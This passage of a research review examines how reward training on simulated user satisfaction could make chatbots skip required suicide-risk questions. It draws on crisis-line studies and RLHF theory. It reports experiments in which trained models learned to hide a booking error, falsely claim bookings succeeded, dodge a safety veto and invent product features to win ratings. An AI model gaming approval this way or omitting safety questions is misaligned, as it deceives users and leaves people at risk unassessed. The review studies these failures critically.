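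The results for the group without a history are less reassuring than that sounds, because only 1.6% of their surveys were positive, probably about ten in all. The odds ratio for the passage of time was 1.04 per step (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09, p = 0.067). Even if each step is a full month, a year at 1.04 would raise the odds by about 60%, and a year at the upper limit of 1.09 would nearly triple them. The estimate of whether taking part one month affected the next month's answer was even less precise, with an interval from 0.07 to 2.19. Every child in the study answered the questions, so there is no comparison group to show how many would have developed suicidal thoughts without being asked.

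The researchers had far more data from the children with a history of suicidal thoughts. Among these children, the odds ratio for time was 0.99 (0.98 to 1.00), so positive results became, if anything, less likely over time. Hennefield and colleagues seem right both to "want to be careful about claiming no risk" and to conclude that clinicians can screen children of this age with confidence that the benefits outweigh the risks.

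A weakness of all studies of this kind is that people can stop answering. If the questions upset someone enough to make them ignore the app, their worst moments never enter the data. *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* (Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which patients recently discharged from psychiatric hospitals answered only about 14% to 21% of the prompts, as well as research in which unanswered prompts predicted suicide attempts. People in crisis have many reasons to ignore their phones, so unanswered prompts don't necessarily mean that the questions did harm. But averages based only on the answers received are likely to understate participants' distress.

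### The people who react badly

In a Dutch study by Kivelä and colleagues, an app questioned 82 adults with current suicidal thoughts four times a day for three weeks. It asked about their mood, who they were with, recent events and their wish to live or die. They answered 78% of the prompts on average. When the researchers asked them afterwards how the questions had affected them, 69% rated the experience as positive, 22% said it had worsened their mood and 18% said it had affected their suicidal thoughts.

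The ratings that the same people gave during the three weeks show no systematic change in positive or negative mood. This is compatible with a fifth of participants feeling that the questions did them no good. An average can stay flat if some people get worse while others get better, and a dip that lasts an hour can fall between two prompts. People may also look back on a hard month and blame the app for some of it.

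Participants were more likely to report bad effects from the questions if they had post-traumatic stress disorder, more traits of borderline personality disorder, or more severe depression, anxiety or suicidal thoughts. The people whom suicide-prevention protocols are most intended to reach were therefore among those most likely to report bad effects.

It is unclear how much of this was due to the questions about suicide, because the app also asked about shame, guilt, loneliness and being a burden to others, and every participant received the suicide questions. In earlier studies that Kivelä and colleagues cite, complaints ranged from 3% of participants feeling worse to 16% finding the procedure stressful or burdensome. Because the Dutch study had only 82 participants, the true share whose mood worsened could be anywhere from about 14% to 32%.

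In the randomised trial *Is suicide assessment harmful to participants?* (2016), 122 people answered a survey with intensive questions about suicide and death, and 137 answered a control version. By the trial's measure, 20% of participants reacted positively to the survey, 24% reacted negatively and the rest were neutral. Depressed participants lost some of their positive mood in both groups. Part of the discomfort therefore seems to come from answering a long list of questions about one's feelings while depressed, whether or not the questions are about suicide. A chatbot that asks one or two direct questions during a conversation may cause less discomfort.

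Spangenberg and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had entered hospital after a suicide attempt or suicidal crisis and had then received phone prompts for up to six months. They coded 31 passages in which participants described no change in their suicidal thoughts or behaviour, seven in which a prompt had made suicidal thoughts stronger and four in which it had set off such thoughts or plans. No participant said that a prompt had led to a suicidal act, although some had attempted suicide during the study. The figures are weak evidence of how common each reaction is, because they count passages rather than people and the interviewers could reach only 27 of the 76 participants who had finished by then. The interviews do show that being asked sometimes brings on suicidal thoughts in some people.

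The participants also disagreed about whether such prompts would work in an acute crisis, when they felt less able and less willing to respond. Being in real danger can therefore make a question unwelcome.

People's reactions to being asked about suicide on a crisis line may be more relevant to a conversation. Samaritans, a British charity, runs a helpline whose volunteers are supposed to ask about suicidal feelings at every contact. Coveney, Pollock and colleagues (2012), in *Callers' Experiences of Contacting a National Suicide Prevention Helpline*, surveyed 1,309 people who had used it by phone, email, text or letter, or in person. Of those who remembered being asked, 578 said how the question had made them feel, and they could choose more than one answer. Of all their answers, 51% were positive, 26% expressed embarrassment or surprise, 16.5% were unsure and 6.4% were negative.

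Those percentages are shares of all answers, so they understate how many people felt awkward. If each person counted at most once in each category, 192 of the 578 people, or one in three, felt embarrassed or surprised, and only 47, about 8%, had a negative reaction. The respondents had chosen to contact a suicide helpline, and almost half of the whole sample had felt suicidal beforehand. They had also volunteered for the survey, which Samaritans paid for, and most of them were women under 45. Coveney and colleagues say that the sample cannot represent everyone who uses the service.

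Some of the dislike is about how the questions are asked. National Elf Service cites research in which young people found formal risk assessment tools inflexible and feared that a result that did not match their experience would invalidate that experience. Clinicians worried that blunt wording would damage their rapport with patients. People might respond worse to a chatbot that recites a form than to a volunteer who works the same question into the conversation.

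### How often crisis workers ask

Crisis workers bound by these protocols often do not ask about suicide. Joiner and colleagues summarise a study in which Mishara's research team listened silently to 1,431 calls to 14 centres in an American network. In 723 of them, just over half, the helper did not ask about suicide. In a group of 474 calls in which the subject did come up, helpers asked nothing about means in 46% and asked only 104 callers about past attempts. In 159 calls, the helper knew that the caller was considering suicide and had settled on a method, but helpers asked only 30 of those callers whether an attempt was in progress.

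*Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (2007), from the same monitoring project, found that centres varied greatly in the kind and quality of help they gave. Years later, RAND evaluators listened to 241 calls at ten centres for *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California*. They again found wide variation in whether staff asked about current risk, past thoughts and past attempts, though most staff built good rapport.

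Other services do somewhat better, but none comes close to asking everyone. In the Samaritans survey, 59% of respondents remembered being asked about suicide in their last contact, but only half of those who had used email did. *Lifeline Crisis Chat* (2022) examined transcripts of 1,034 online chats that the American Lifeline had handled in 2015. In 869 of them, the visitor had reported current or recent suicidal thoughts in a survey before the chat began. Counsellors built rapport in 93.3% of these chats but assessed suicide risk in only 67.7%, which left about 280 without an assessment. Some counsellors may have felt that the survey made it unnecessary to ask, but its results could not show whether the person had a plan or had already taken an overdose.

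Joiner and colleagues describe a follow-up of 801 callers whom crisis centres had classed as not suicidal. Of these, 52 (6.5%) said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they rang, and 27 of the 52 said they had told the crisis worker. The centres had not assessed their risk. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* reports a figure of nearly 12%, which also includes callers whose suicidal thoughts came after the call.

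Nearly all of these helpers built rapport, so they were not cold or indifferent. Their reluctance to ask about suicide seems to come partly from their own attitudes. *Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers* surveyed counsellors at a telephone emergency service that does not require them to ask. Of these counsellors, 26% said they never asked concrete questions about suicide risk, or asked only if the caller mentioned suicide first. Counsellors with less stigmatising views of depression, and those who rated themselves as very well informed about suicide, asked more readily.

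Human practice is therefore a poor target for a chatbot. A model that imitated the Lifeline chats perfectly would be warm in nine out of ten conversations but would skip the risk assessment in a third of the conversations that needed it, even before any reward encouraged it to do so.

### What callers' ratings measure

Callers generally report that crisis lines help them. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reviewed nine studies of telephone lines in several countries. All nine found less suicidal distress after the calls, although they measured it in very different ways. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American centres and found that suicidality fell significantly during the call. Only 35% of these callers took part in the follow-up.

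The most detailed evidence on whether callers value a risk assessment comes from Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*. They interviewed 437 suicidal adults an average of 13 days after a call to one of 12 centres. Callers rated their counsellor on three scales. The first covered connection, such as listening and showing empathy, and the second covered solving problems together. The third covered safety, and measured how far the counsellor had helped the caller share any thoughts of suicide, understood how much danger the caller was in, found ways to keep the caller safe and brought out reasons for living.

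Higher ratings on all three scales were associated with better outcomes. For each extra point on the safety scale, the odds that a caller said the call had helped "a lot" rather than "a little" were 55% higher (odds ratio 1.55, 95% confidence interval 1.38 to 1.73), and the odds that suicidal thoughts had returned since the call were 13% lower (0.87, 0.80 to 0.95).

On these figures, callers' sense that a counsellor had dealt with their safety was as closely tied to whether their suicidal thoughts returned as their sense that the counsellor had listened. From the bottom of the scale to the top, the odds ratio works out at about 0.38 for safety and 0.44 for connection. Each point on the connection scale went with a larger fall in the odds, 24% (odds ratio 0.76, 0.64 to 0.91), but that scale had only four levels, against eight for safety, because nearly everyone gave high marks for connection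 and the researchers merged the low scores.

These findings are all correlational. The callers rated the counsellor and the outcome in the same interview, and someone who came away feeling better may remember the whole call more favourably. A caller who was already recovering may also have been easier to help. The sample was also selective. Counsellors chose which callers to approach and left out anyone who needed emergency services. They approached 1,169 people, of whom 900 agreed to further contact. The researchers selected 642 of these, found 22 ineligible and completed interviews with 437. People who hung up in anger when the counsellor mentioned suicide were unlikely to be included.

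The interviews do show how loosely satisfaction tracks danger. Nearly all the callers (97.7%) said the call had helped at least a little, yet 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts again by the time of the interview. More than 160 people must therefore have found the call helpful and later had suicidal thoughts again. These thoughts returned nearly twice as often among callers who had been extremely likely to act on them as among those who had not been at all likely to (51.6% against 27.9%). The two groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they found the call, so a developer who saw only the helpfulness ratings could not have told them apart.

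The same gap appears with safety plans. Among callers who had made a safety plan for the current crisis, 74.1% said the call had helped a lot, compared with 55.1% of those who had not. But having a plan made no significant difference to whether suicidal thoughts returned. Plans may still be useful, since their purpose is to keep people safe when the thoughts return, but Gould and colleagues did not measure whether they did so.

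*Suicide lifeline call components and caller satisfaction*, a small survey of 75 people, likewise found that callers and texters were more satisfied when the counsellor had introduced a safety plan and taken them through several of its questions. Such findings count against the simplest version of the worry about satisfaction rewards, which is that everything a protocol requires lowers users' approval. With real users, a reward based on satisfaction might well encourage safety planning.

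The ratings also depend on what the researcher asks and when. At the end of their last contact, Samaritans users gave a median score of 9 out of 10 for feeling listened to and 7 for no longer feeling suicidal, but only 5 for happiness and 4 on a scale where 10 meant not depressed. They scored the helpfulness of the contact at 7. A good crisis conversation can leave a person safer but still miserable, and a reward based on the user's mood at the end would give that conversation a mediocre score.

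The initial question about suicide is the part of the protocol that a score based on simulated user satisfaction is most likely to discourage. The trials give no reason to think that the question harms more than a very few people, if any, and it makes possible the help that callers later value. Yet perhaps a third of people were embarrassed or surprised to be asked, even though they had contacted a suicide helpline.

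## How a satisfaction reward can make a required question rarer

If a simulated user's satisfaction score drops a little whenever the chatbot asks about suicide, a short calculation predicts how much less often the chatbot will ask after training. The argument is theoretical, and its score penalties, rates and moods are illustrations rather than measurements.

### Reward against distance from the reference model

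Training on a reward usually pursues two aims at once. The algorithm searches for the policy with the highest value of

average reward − β × divergence from the reference model.

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over replies drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of each reply's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the reference model. It is zero if training has changed nothing, and it grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, explains that the penalty keeps the policy close to replies whose language is known to be reasonable.

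For any one message, the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so one reply can gain only if another loses. At the best division, shifting a sliver of probability from one reply to another brings no improvement. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) works this out with calculus. At the optimum, a reply's reward minus β times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one comes to the same number for every reply. Rearranging gives the solution:

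new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", since the results have to be scaled to add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the policy, so only differences in reward between replies matter. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) proves that no other policy does as well. It also notes that physicists have long known this form as the Boltzmann distribution, and that direct preference optimisation builds on it.

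### From 60% to 17%, or to 1%

Suppose the reference model asks about suicide in 60% of risk conversations, and replies that ask receive 0.1 less reward than replies that don't. On the scale that Wang and colleagues use, that difference is ten mood points out of 100, the most their simulated user's mood can fall after a single reply.

The odds of asking start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. Training multiplies them by exp(−0.1/β). With β = 0.05, the multiplier is exp(−2), about 0.135, which leaves odds of 0.20 and an asking rate of about 17%. With β = 0.02, the multiplier is exp(−5), about 0.007, and the asking rate falls to about 1%.

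The rate stops falling at 17% in the first case because a further drop would add more to the penalty than to the reward. The fall from 60% to 17% raises the average reward by 0.043 and incurs a penalty of 0.020. Going on to zero would raise the reward by another 0.017 but the penalty by another 0.026.

The effect depends only on the ratio of the drop in mood score to β, so even a mild dislike can make a question much rarer if the penalty is weak. If a question lowers the mood score by two points, the rate at which it is asked falls from 60% to 50% with β = 0.05, and to 36% with β = 0.02. Random errors in the mood scores tend to cancel out over many conversations, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a consistent bias among human raters does not cancel out and passes into the trained policy.

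The starting rate also matters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the same formula to explain why training makes models agree with users' false beliefs. It shows that the change in any behaviour scales with p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's original rate, and concludes that a model that almost always or almost never does something will hardly change. That conclusion depends on β. A model that asks the required question 99% of the time before training still asks it 93% of the time after training with β = 0.05, but only 40% of the time with β = 0.02.

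The formula also affects how often each wording of the question appears. Suppose half of the replies that ask the question do so directly, which lowers their score by ten points, and half use a wording that invites a "no", which lowers it by two. With β = 0.05, the direct questions fall from 30% of all replies to 6%, while the leading ones rise from 30% to 31%. Their combined share falls only from 60% to 38%.

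### Algorithms with a weaker brake

Real training only approximates this solution. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm, moves towards it in small steps and may stop before reaching it, which would preserve some of the questions. Other training choices remove more of them.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several replies to the same message and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) analyse the case of a message with only two possible replies. In large groups, the result depends on which reply has the higher reward, not on how much higher it is. With β = 0.04, the default in a popular software library, their formula gives a fall in the asking rate from 60% to below 0.1%, whether the question lowers the mood score by ten points or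 a tenth of a point.

Real replies differ in many ways that affect mood, so a tenth of a point would normally be small compared with the spread in rewards. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) derives a result for GRPO in which the exponent contains the standardised reward, so the effect depends on how much reward is lost by asking, relative to that spread. But the spread shrinks as training makes the replies more alike, and the same small dislike of the question then has a larger effect.

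Some developers omit the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues, who trained models with both algorithms, say they left it out of their GRPO updates. Without it, nothing in the formula keeps the model from moving all the way to the highest-scoring replies.

Training in rounds can have a similar effect. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, point out that a developer who replaces the reference model with the latest policy after each round no longer ties the model to its starting point. In the example with β = 0.05, three such rounds would lower the asking rate from 60% to 17%, then 2.7%, then 0.4%.

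### When the relief comes later

So far the reward lost by asking has been a single number, but a conversation has many turns. Xiong and colleagues extend the formula to many turns by replacing the immediate reward in the exponent with the expected value of the rest of the conversation, averaged over the other party's possible replies. They applied it to models that solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter, but the result also covers a simulated user whose replies vary.

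Suppose asking the question lowers the user's mood by 8 points now and raises it by 12 later with probability p. The expected change in the final mood is 12p − 8, which is positive only if p exceeds two thirds. A reward based on the next turn alone includes the loss but not the gain, so it discourages asking even when the gain is certain. The table shows the asking rate after training with β = 0.05, starting from 60%.

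| Chance of later relief | Expected change in final mood | Asking rate, final-mood reward | Asking rate, next-turn reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −4.4 | 38% | 23% |
| 50% | −2.0 | 50% | 23% |
| 67% | 0 | 60% | 23% |
| 90% | +2.8 | 72% | 23% |

Many systems fall between these two extremes. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* gives +1, 0 or −1 for the emotion in the simulated user's next message, but also counts later turns at a discount. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) sums discounted emotion scores over a fixed number of future turns. With a sum like this, asking the question lowers the score by 8 points on every turn until relief arrives and raises it by 4 points on every turn after that. Even if relief is certain, it has to last more than twice as long as the discomfort for the question to raise the total, and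 discounting means it has to last even longer.

A reward calculated over only a few turns can leave out a question's later benefit entirely. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of a support strategy by simulating at most three further turns, which an AI judge rates for qualities such as empathy and naturalness. That estimate would not include relief that came on the fourth turn.

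*Bimodal Speech Emotion Recognition Using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2019) argues that a dialogue system bringing bad news should not lose reward for the distress that anyone would expect. The same approach could remove the immediate penalty for asking about suicide. If a developer estimated that the question normally lowers mood by 8 points and subtracted that estimate from the measured drop, a next-turn reward would leave the asking rate at 60%. The estimate would have to be right, and an overestimate would reward needless questions.

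### Conversations that end too soon

In the system that Wang and colleagues built, a conversation stops with a reward of zero when the simulated user's mood falls to zero. Suppose a simulated user is at 8 points and would reach 50 by the end with ordinary comforting replies. A question that lowers the user's mood by 8 points ends the conversation before the question can bring any relief, so asking it reduces the reward by 50 points rather than 8. With β = 0.05, the asking rate under the formula falls from 60% to about one in 15,000.

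Moods this low are common early in training. When Wang and colleagues tested their model before training it, 76% of conversations ended below 10 points. The simulated users nearest to zero are also the most distressed, so the stopping rule most discourages the question where a protocol most requires it. The rule also encourages waiting, because a policy can avoid the risk by asking only after the mood has risen, whereas the 988 Lifeline wants the question asked early.

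Zou and colleagues give zero return to simulated continuations that end prematurely and exclude them from one part of training. This sensibly discourages a chatbot from cutting a conversation short. But if asking about suicide led to such an ending one time in five, the question's estimated value would fall by a fifth, however well the other four conversations went.

A conversation can also end because the user is content. *EmoLLM* (2026) stops a simulated conversation once the user's message contains a phrase such as "thank you", "that's all" or "I'm done". If the user thanks the chatbot for a warm reply that omits the required question, the conversation ends with a good score before the chatbot has another chance to ask it. "I'm done" is a worse signal because, if the program simply searches for the words, a simulated user who writes "I'm done with all of it" ends the conversation just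 when a helper should ask.

### One conversation in 500

Suppose one conversation in 500 involves suicide risk. If training removes the question from all such conversations, the average reward rises by at most 0.1/500, or 0.0002, a fiftieth of a mood point. No developer would notice a change that small, and if one did, it would look like an improvement. If rewards vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 0.3, a tester would need about 18 million conversations with each model before a difference of 0.0002 reached twice its standard error.

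The rarity of people at risk also affects what the model learns from ambiguous messages. Suppose one in 20 senders of a message like "I'm so tired of everything" is at risk, and the question lowers the mood of each of the other 19 by two points. Asking then raises the average reward only if it lifts the mood of the person at risk by more than 38 points. If only one sender in 500 is at risk, the gain would have to exceed 998 points on a scale that stops at 100, so asking would lower the average reward however much it helped the people at risk.

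The training scenarios may include no suicide risk. Wang and colleagues used 500 scenarios built around eight wishes, such as wanting praise, practical advice or agreement that one is not at fault. None of the eight concerns suicide or safety. The formula treats every message separately, so it gives no prediction for risk conversations if none appeared in training. But a language model uses the same weights for every conversation. If questions about suicide lower the reward with simulated users who have only had a bad week, the model may learn to avoid those questions everywhere, though experiments are needed to show whether it does.

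### No life after the chat

Suppose asking the required question prevents one later suicide attempt in every 1,000 risk conversations and leaves all 1,000 people ten mood points lower when the chat ends. Most people would accept that trade-off. But the simulation ends with the last message, so the reward includes the 1,000 lower moods and omits the benefit of preventing a later attempt.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this problem by separating the value a person expects at the end of a conversation from the value of what happens afterwards. The expected value depends on the person's beliefs, which the chatbot can influence. In simulated shopping conversations, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while the real value of the purchases fell, partly because the model falsely claimed that products had the features customers wanted.

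Their remedy is to simulate the outcome and show it to the evaluator before asking for a rating. With this change, satisfaction and real value rose together in the shopping task. They argue that the simulated outcomes need not be accurate, as long as the chatbot's words cannot distort them.

That argument addresses a chatbot that makes the future look better than it is. It applies less well to a question whose benefit is preventing a rare event. A program can check a purchase against a list of features, but no such list exists for how a suicidal person's night would have gone. If the simulated future almost never contains a suicide attempt, seeing it gives an evaluator no more reason to value the question.

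### When the same formula makes the question more common

The formula doesn't single out questions about suicide, and it can also make them more common. If asking earns 0.1 more than not asking, the rate rises from 60% to 92% with β = 0.05, and to more than 99% with β = 0.02. A model that initially asks only 2% of the time would reach 13% or 75%, respectively. One that never asks would stay at zero, because the formula multiplies the old probability. In practice, an algorithm can't reward a question that never appears among its samples.

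The developer has a good deal of control over whether asking the question raises or lowers the reward. In Wang and colleagues' system, a language model writes each simulated user's background from a hidden intention and must specify which kinds of reply will raise or lower the user's mood. A developer could write the intention "You are thinking about suicide and want someone to notice and ask you directly." The simulated user is not allowed to reveal its hidden intention, so the chatbot would have to find it by asking.

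Such a persona helps only if it is harder to please with reassurance alone. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of their simulated user. The standard one, which may respond well to general encouragement that misses its goal, accepted 52% of the support strategies it was offered, while the demanding one accepted 33%. If a question raises the mood by 10 points and plain reassurance raises it by 8, asking has an advantage of only 2 points, and with β = 0.05 the rate of asking goes from 60% to 69% rather than 92%. But models trained with the demanding version scored worse, even when tested on it.

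What the reward measures can also determine whether asking a required question raises or lowers it. *EIBench* combines two final scores, one for how upset the simulated user is and one for trust and willingness to engage. If a question leaves the user 8 points more upset but 12 points more trusting, and the two scales are comparable, asking raises the reward when the trust score has more than 40% of the total weight.

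A satisfaction reward can make one required question more common and the others rarer. For example, a simulated user who longs to be noticed may welcome the first question but resent the ones about means or past attempts. If every persona wants to be asked, the policy may also learn to ask people who are only tired, though that error is acceptable under the protocols.

When training is gentle, the theory predicts fewer questions if, among the reference model's own replies, those that ask receive a lower average reward than those that don't. This is likely when most simulated users who send ambiguous messages are not suicidal, when the reward covers only the next turn or two, or when a low mood ends the conversation. The theory predicts more questions if replies that ask receive a higher average reward. For that to happen, enough simulated users must want to be asked, reassurance alone must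 not satisfy them, and the conversation must last until their relief shows. If the averages are equal, the rate of asking should stay the same.

Shapira and colleagues point out that strong training can break this rule, because the exponential gives the highest scores far more weight. Suppose every reply that asks the question earns 0.50, while 90% of the other replies earn 0.40 and 10% earn 0.80 because they are exceptionally soothing. Replies that ask score higher on average, 0.50 against 0.44. With weaker training (β = 0.5), the share of replies that ask rises from 60% to 62%. With stronger training (β = 0.05), it falls to about 4%, because the exceptionally soothing replies become far more common. A developer who checked only the averages would have expected it to rise in both cases.

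Shapira and colleagues also tested the rule on agreement with false beliefs. They optimised for reward by sampling many answers to each prompt and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. Agreement rose on prompts where the reward model had preferred it on average and fell on the others, so the direction of the gap was a useful guide in that setting. The size of the change is harder to predict, because their theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, which real training lacks.

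## Training experiments on simulated or AI-judged preferences

The formula predicts whether the rate of asking should rise or fall, but only an experiment can show what happens to an actual model. In the closest experiments, researchers trained models on AI-judged preferences, simulated moods or simulated clicks and then examined the replies. They measured how often the models asked follow-up questions of any kind, how much they praised, and whether they still mentioned things that users would rather not hear, but none counted questions about suicide before and after training.

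### Fewer follow-up questions after preference training

Human helpers ask far more questions than chatbots do. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took 100 online conversations in which one crowdworker described a personal problem and another offered support. For each message the helper had written, the researchers gave a language model the preceding conversation and had it write a replacement.

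GPT-4 then sorted the messages by type. Follow-up questions ask for more about something the person has said, clarifying questions check what the person meant, and acknowledgements only signal understanding. The table shows how often each type appeared.

| Who wrote the message | Follow-up question | Clarifying question | Acknowledgement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human helpers | 27.9% | 3.1% | 12.9% |
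| GPT-3.5, older instruction-following version | 29.4% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5, chat version | 10.8% | 0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4 | 12.3% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Mistral 7B before preference training | 20.0% | 0.5% | 12.1% |
| Mistral 7B after preference training | 16.0% | 0.9% | 19.1% |
| GPT-3.5, chat version, told to ask | 42.3% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

The chat version of GPT-3.5 never asked a clarifying question, the kind a helper needs to ask after a message like "I'm just so tired of everything". The older version asked follow-up questions about as often as people did, so something in the newer training may have reduced them. OpenAI keeps that training private, so outsiders can't tell which part of it, if any, had this effect.

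Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, first to imitate good replies and then with direct preference optimisation on a public collection of synthetic preferences, in which an AI judge had rated the replies. Follow-up questions fell from 20.0% of messages to 16.0%, and messages that only acknowledged the person rose from 12.1% to 19.1%.

The odds of a follow-up question fell by about a quarter. The same proportional drop in odds would take a model that asks about suicide in 60% of risk conversations down to 53%. That loss is modest, but the margins of error around the two follow-up figures overlap, so the true change could be close to zero or much larger.

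The study also reports that agreement with the human helpers about when to ask a follow-up question declined as preference training went on (a correlation of −0.70 over ten saved versions of the model). This result concerns the timing of questions, not their number. Successive versions of one model have much in common, so these ten are weaker evidence than ten separately trained models would be.

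The preference data may explain the drop in questions. A question appeared in 13.8% of the replies that the judge preferred and in 18.4% of those it rejected, and the formula implies that training on such pairs should make questions rarer. The preferences covered general instructions, where a question may only delay the answer, yet the drop appeared in conversations about personal troubles. This is some evidence that a habit learned in one kind of conversation carries over to another, which matters if a developer's training scenarios never mention suicide.

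Shaikh and colleagues also tested Llama 7B models that another team had trained on real people's preferences rather than an AI judge's. The three kinds of message became less frequent in these models too, by an average of 7.0% after training with PPO and 12.1% after direct preference optimisation.

Telling the chat version of GPT-3.5 to ask questions when necessary had a much larger effect than any of this training. Its follow-up questions nearly quadrupled, to one and a half times the human rate. Shaikh and colleagues consider this overeager, because the model still often asked at different moments from the human helpers. But its agreement with them on follow-up questions rose from 0.12 to 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and people agreed with one another only at 0.36. Even if the model does ask too often, that is a better error in a suicide protocol than asking too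 rarely.

The study used models from 2023 and mentions suicide only to explain why helpers need to ask questions. A model might ask fewer questions about someone's new job and still ask just as many about suicide.

### A higher mood score, with no count of questions

Wang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the simulated user's final mood as the reward for the whole conversation, whereas the judge behind those preferences did not rate mood. On 100 test scenarios, the average final mood rose from 13.3 to 79.2 in the best version, which writes out its reasoning before each reply. The share of conversations that ended with a mood below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The best commercial model they tested scored 82.4.

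The same language model, DeepSeek-V3, simulated the user in both training and testing, so the rise mainly shows that the chatbot learned to score well with this simulator. The score rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1, in casual conversation, which the training scenarios did not cover.

The conversation also ends when the mood score reaches 100, so a model that gets there as quickly as possible has no later turn in which to ask anything.

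To see how the model had raised its scores, Wang and colleagues had an AI judge label each reply for praise, deep empathy, helping the user vent, advice and analysis of the problem. They also calculated the average change in the user's mood after each kind of support. At the start of training, nearly every kind lowered it. By the end, praise and deep empathy raised it, and the model used both much more often. In the best version, deep empathy became more than eight times as common, while advice stayed rare.

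That list has no category for questions, so the results cannot show whether questions became rarer. A longer list in the study's appendix, which the team used to profile each model's style, has separate categories for questions about what happened and questions about the user's state of mind, but the study gives no figures for either.

In one printed conversation, a user is upset because colleagues dismissed an idea at a meeting, and the best model replies four times with sympathy, encouragement and offers of help. Its only questions are rhetorical. This is a single example, chosen to illustrate style. The user's hidden wish was for sincere praise, so the model gave what the persona called for, but the same behaviour would be a failure with a user who was hinting at suicide.

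Versions trained without the written reasoning tended to settle on stock phrases such as "I'm here for you". The phrase itself is fine, but if a suicidal user received only such replies, no one would find out during the conversation that the user was suicidal.

### Simulated clicks and the bad news that disappeared

Williams and Carroll studied what happens when some users reward replies that are bad for them. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had safety training and behaved well in most of their scenarios. In the therapy scenarios, a simulated user described a problem such as gambling, drinking or violence, and the chatbot wrote a single reply. A language model then predicted how the user would rate the reply. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones.

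When every simulated user approved of being encouraged to indulge the habit, the chatbot began encouraging them within a few rounds and stopped mentioning the consequences. It could also single out such users when they were only 2% of the total, because each conversation came with notes on the user's history and character. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the problem was not limited to Llama.

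A scenario about booking tickets is closer to this report's question than the therapy scenarios are. The chatbot tried to make a booking, but the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. As it was trained on these ratings, the chatbot stopped mentioning the error and often told users that the booking had succeeded. Like a question about suicide, an error message is something a user may dislike hearing but still need to hear.

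The comparison is imperfect because a failed booking only disappoints the user, whereas some suicidal people are relieved when someone asks about suicide. A model that can learn to flatter only 2% of users could also, in principle, learn to ask the 2% who want to be asked. But it would need cues as clear as the notes in this experiment, and people who hide suicidal thoughts give few.

None of the twelve therapy themes was suicide or self-harm, and the experiment did not count the questions the model asked. Each conversation had only one model reply, so the model could not be rewarded for what a user revealed in answer to a question. The personas were designed to reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows how such feedback affects a model, but not how common such feedback is.

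### What happened when the researchers added safeguards

Williams and Carroll tried two ways of preventing the harm while still training on simulated approval. The first was to mix in examples from public safety datasets. Even when these examples made up to 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But they improved the model's results on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the model safer than it was.

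The other safeguard was a veto. GPT-4o-mini read the conversations before training and removed those in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. The team tried basing the veto on a general instruction, a set of written principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, they used the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. The vetoes often helped, but no version was consistently best.

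In the booking scenario, the veto stopped the chatbot from lying about whether bookings had succeeded. The chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the trip, which the veto did not block. In the therapy scenarios, the veto blocked most of the blatant cases, but the chatbot still learned from the remaining borderline cases to encourage bad habits.

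Such a veto would have even more trouble catching a missing question. A judge looking for harmful statements would find none in a kind reply that tells a tired user to get some sleep. To catch the omission, the judge would have to identify that the user's message called for a question and then check whether the reply contained one.

### Seven techniques, none of them for a crisis

*DeepSAGE* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026) did include suicidal messages in a test. Its system conducts a simulated first session of cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. The session has eleven stages, from a greeting to the client's feedback, with a mood check but no stage for assessing risk.

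At each turn, a small neural network chooses one of seven techniques, such as offering support, asking for clarification or helping the client name a feeling. A language model then writes a reply that uses the chosen technique. Only the small network is trained, so the policy here assigns probabilities to techniques rather than to whole replies. The same language model plays the client, who has either an anxiety disorder or major depression.

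The reward for each turn is

½ × relevance + ½ × self-disclosure − 0.001 × turns spent in the current stage.

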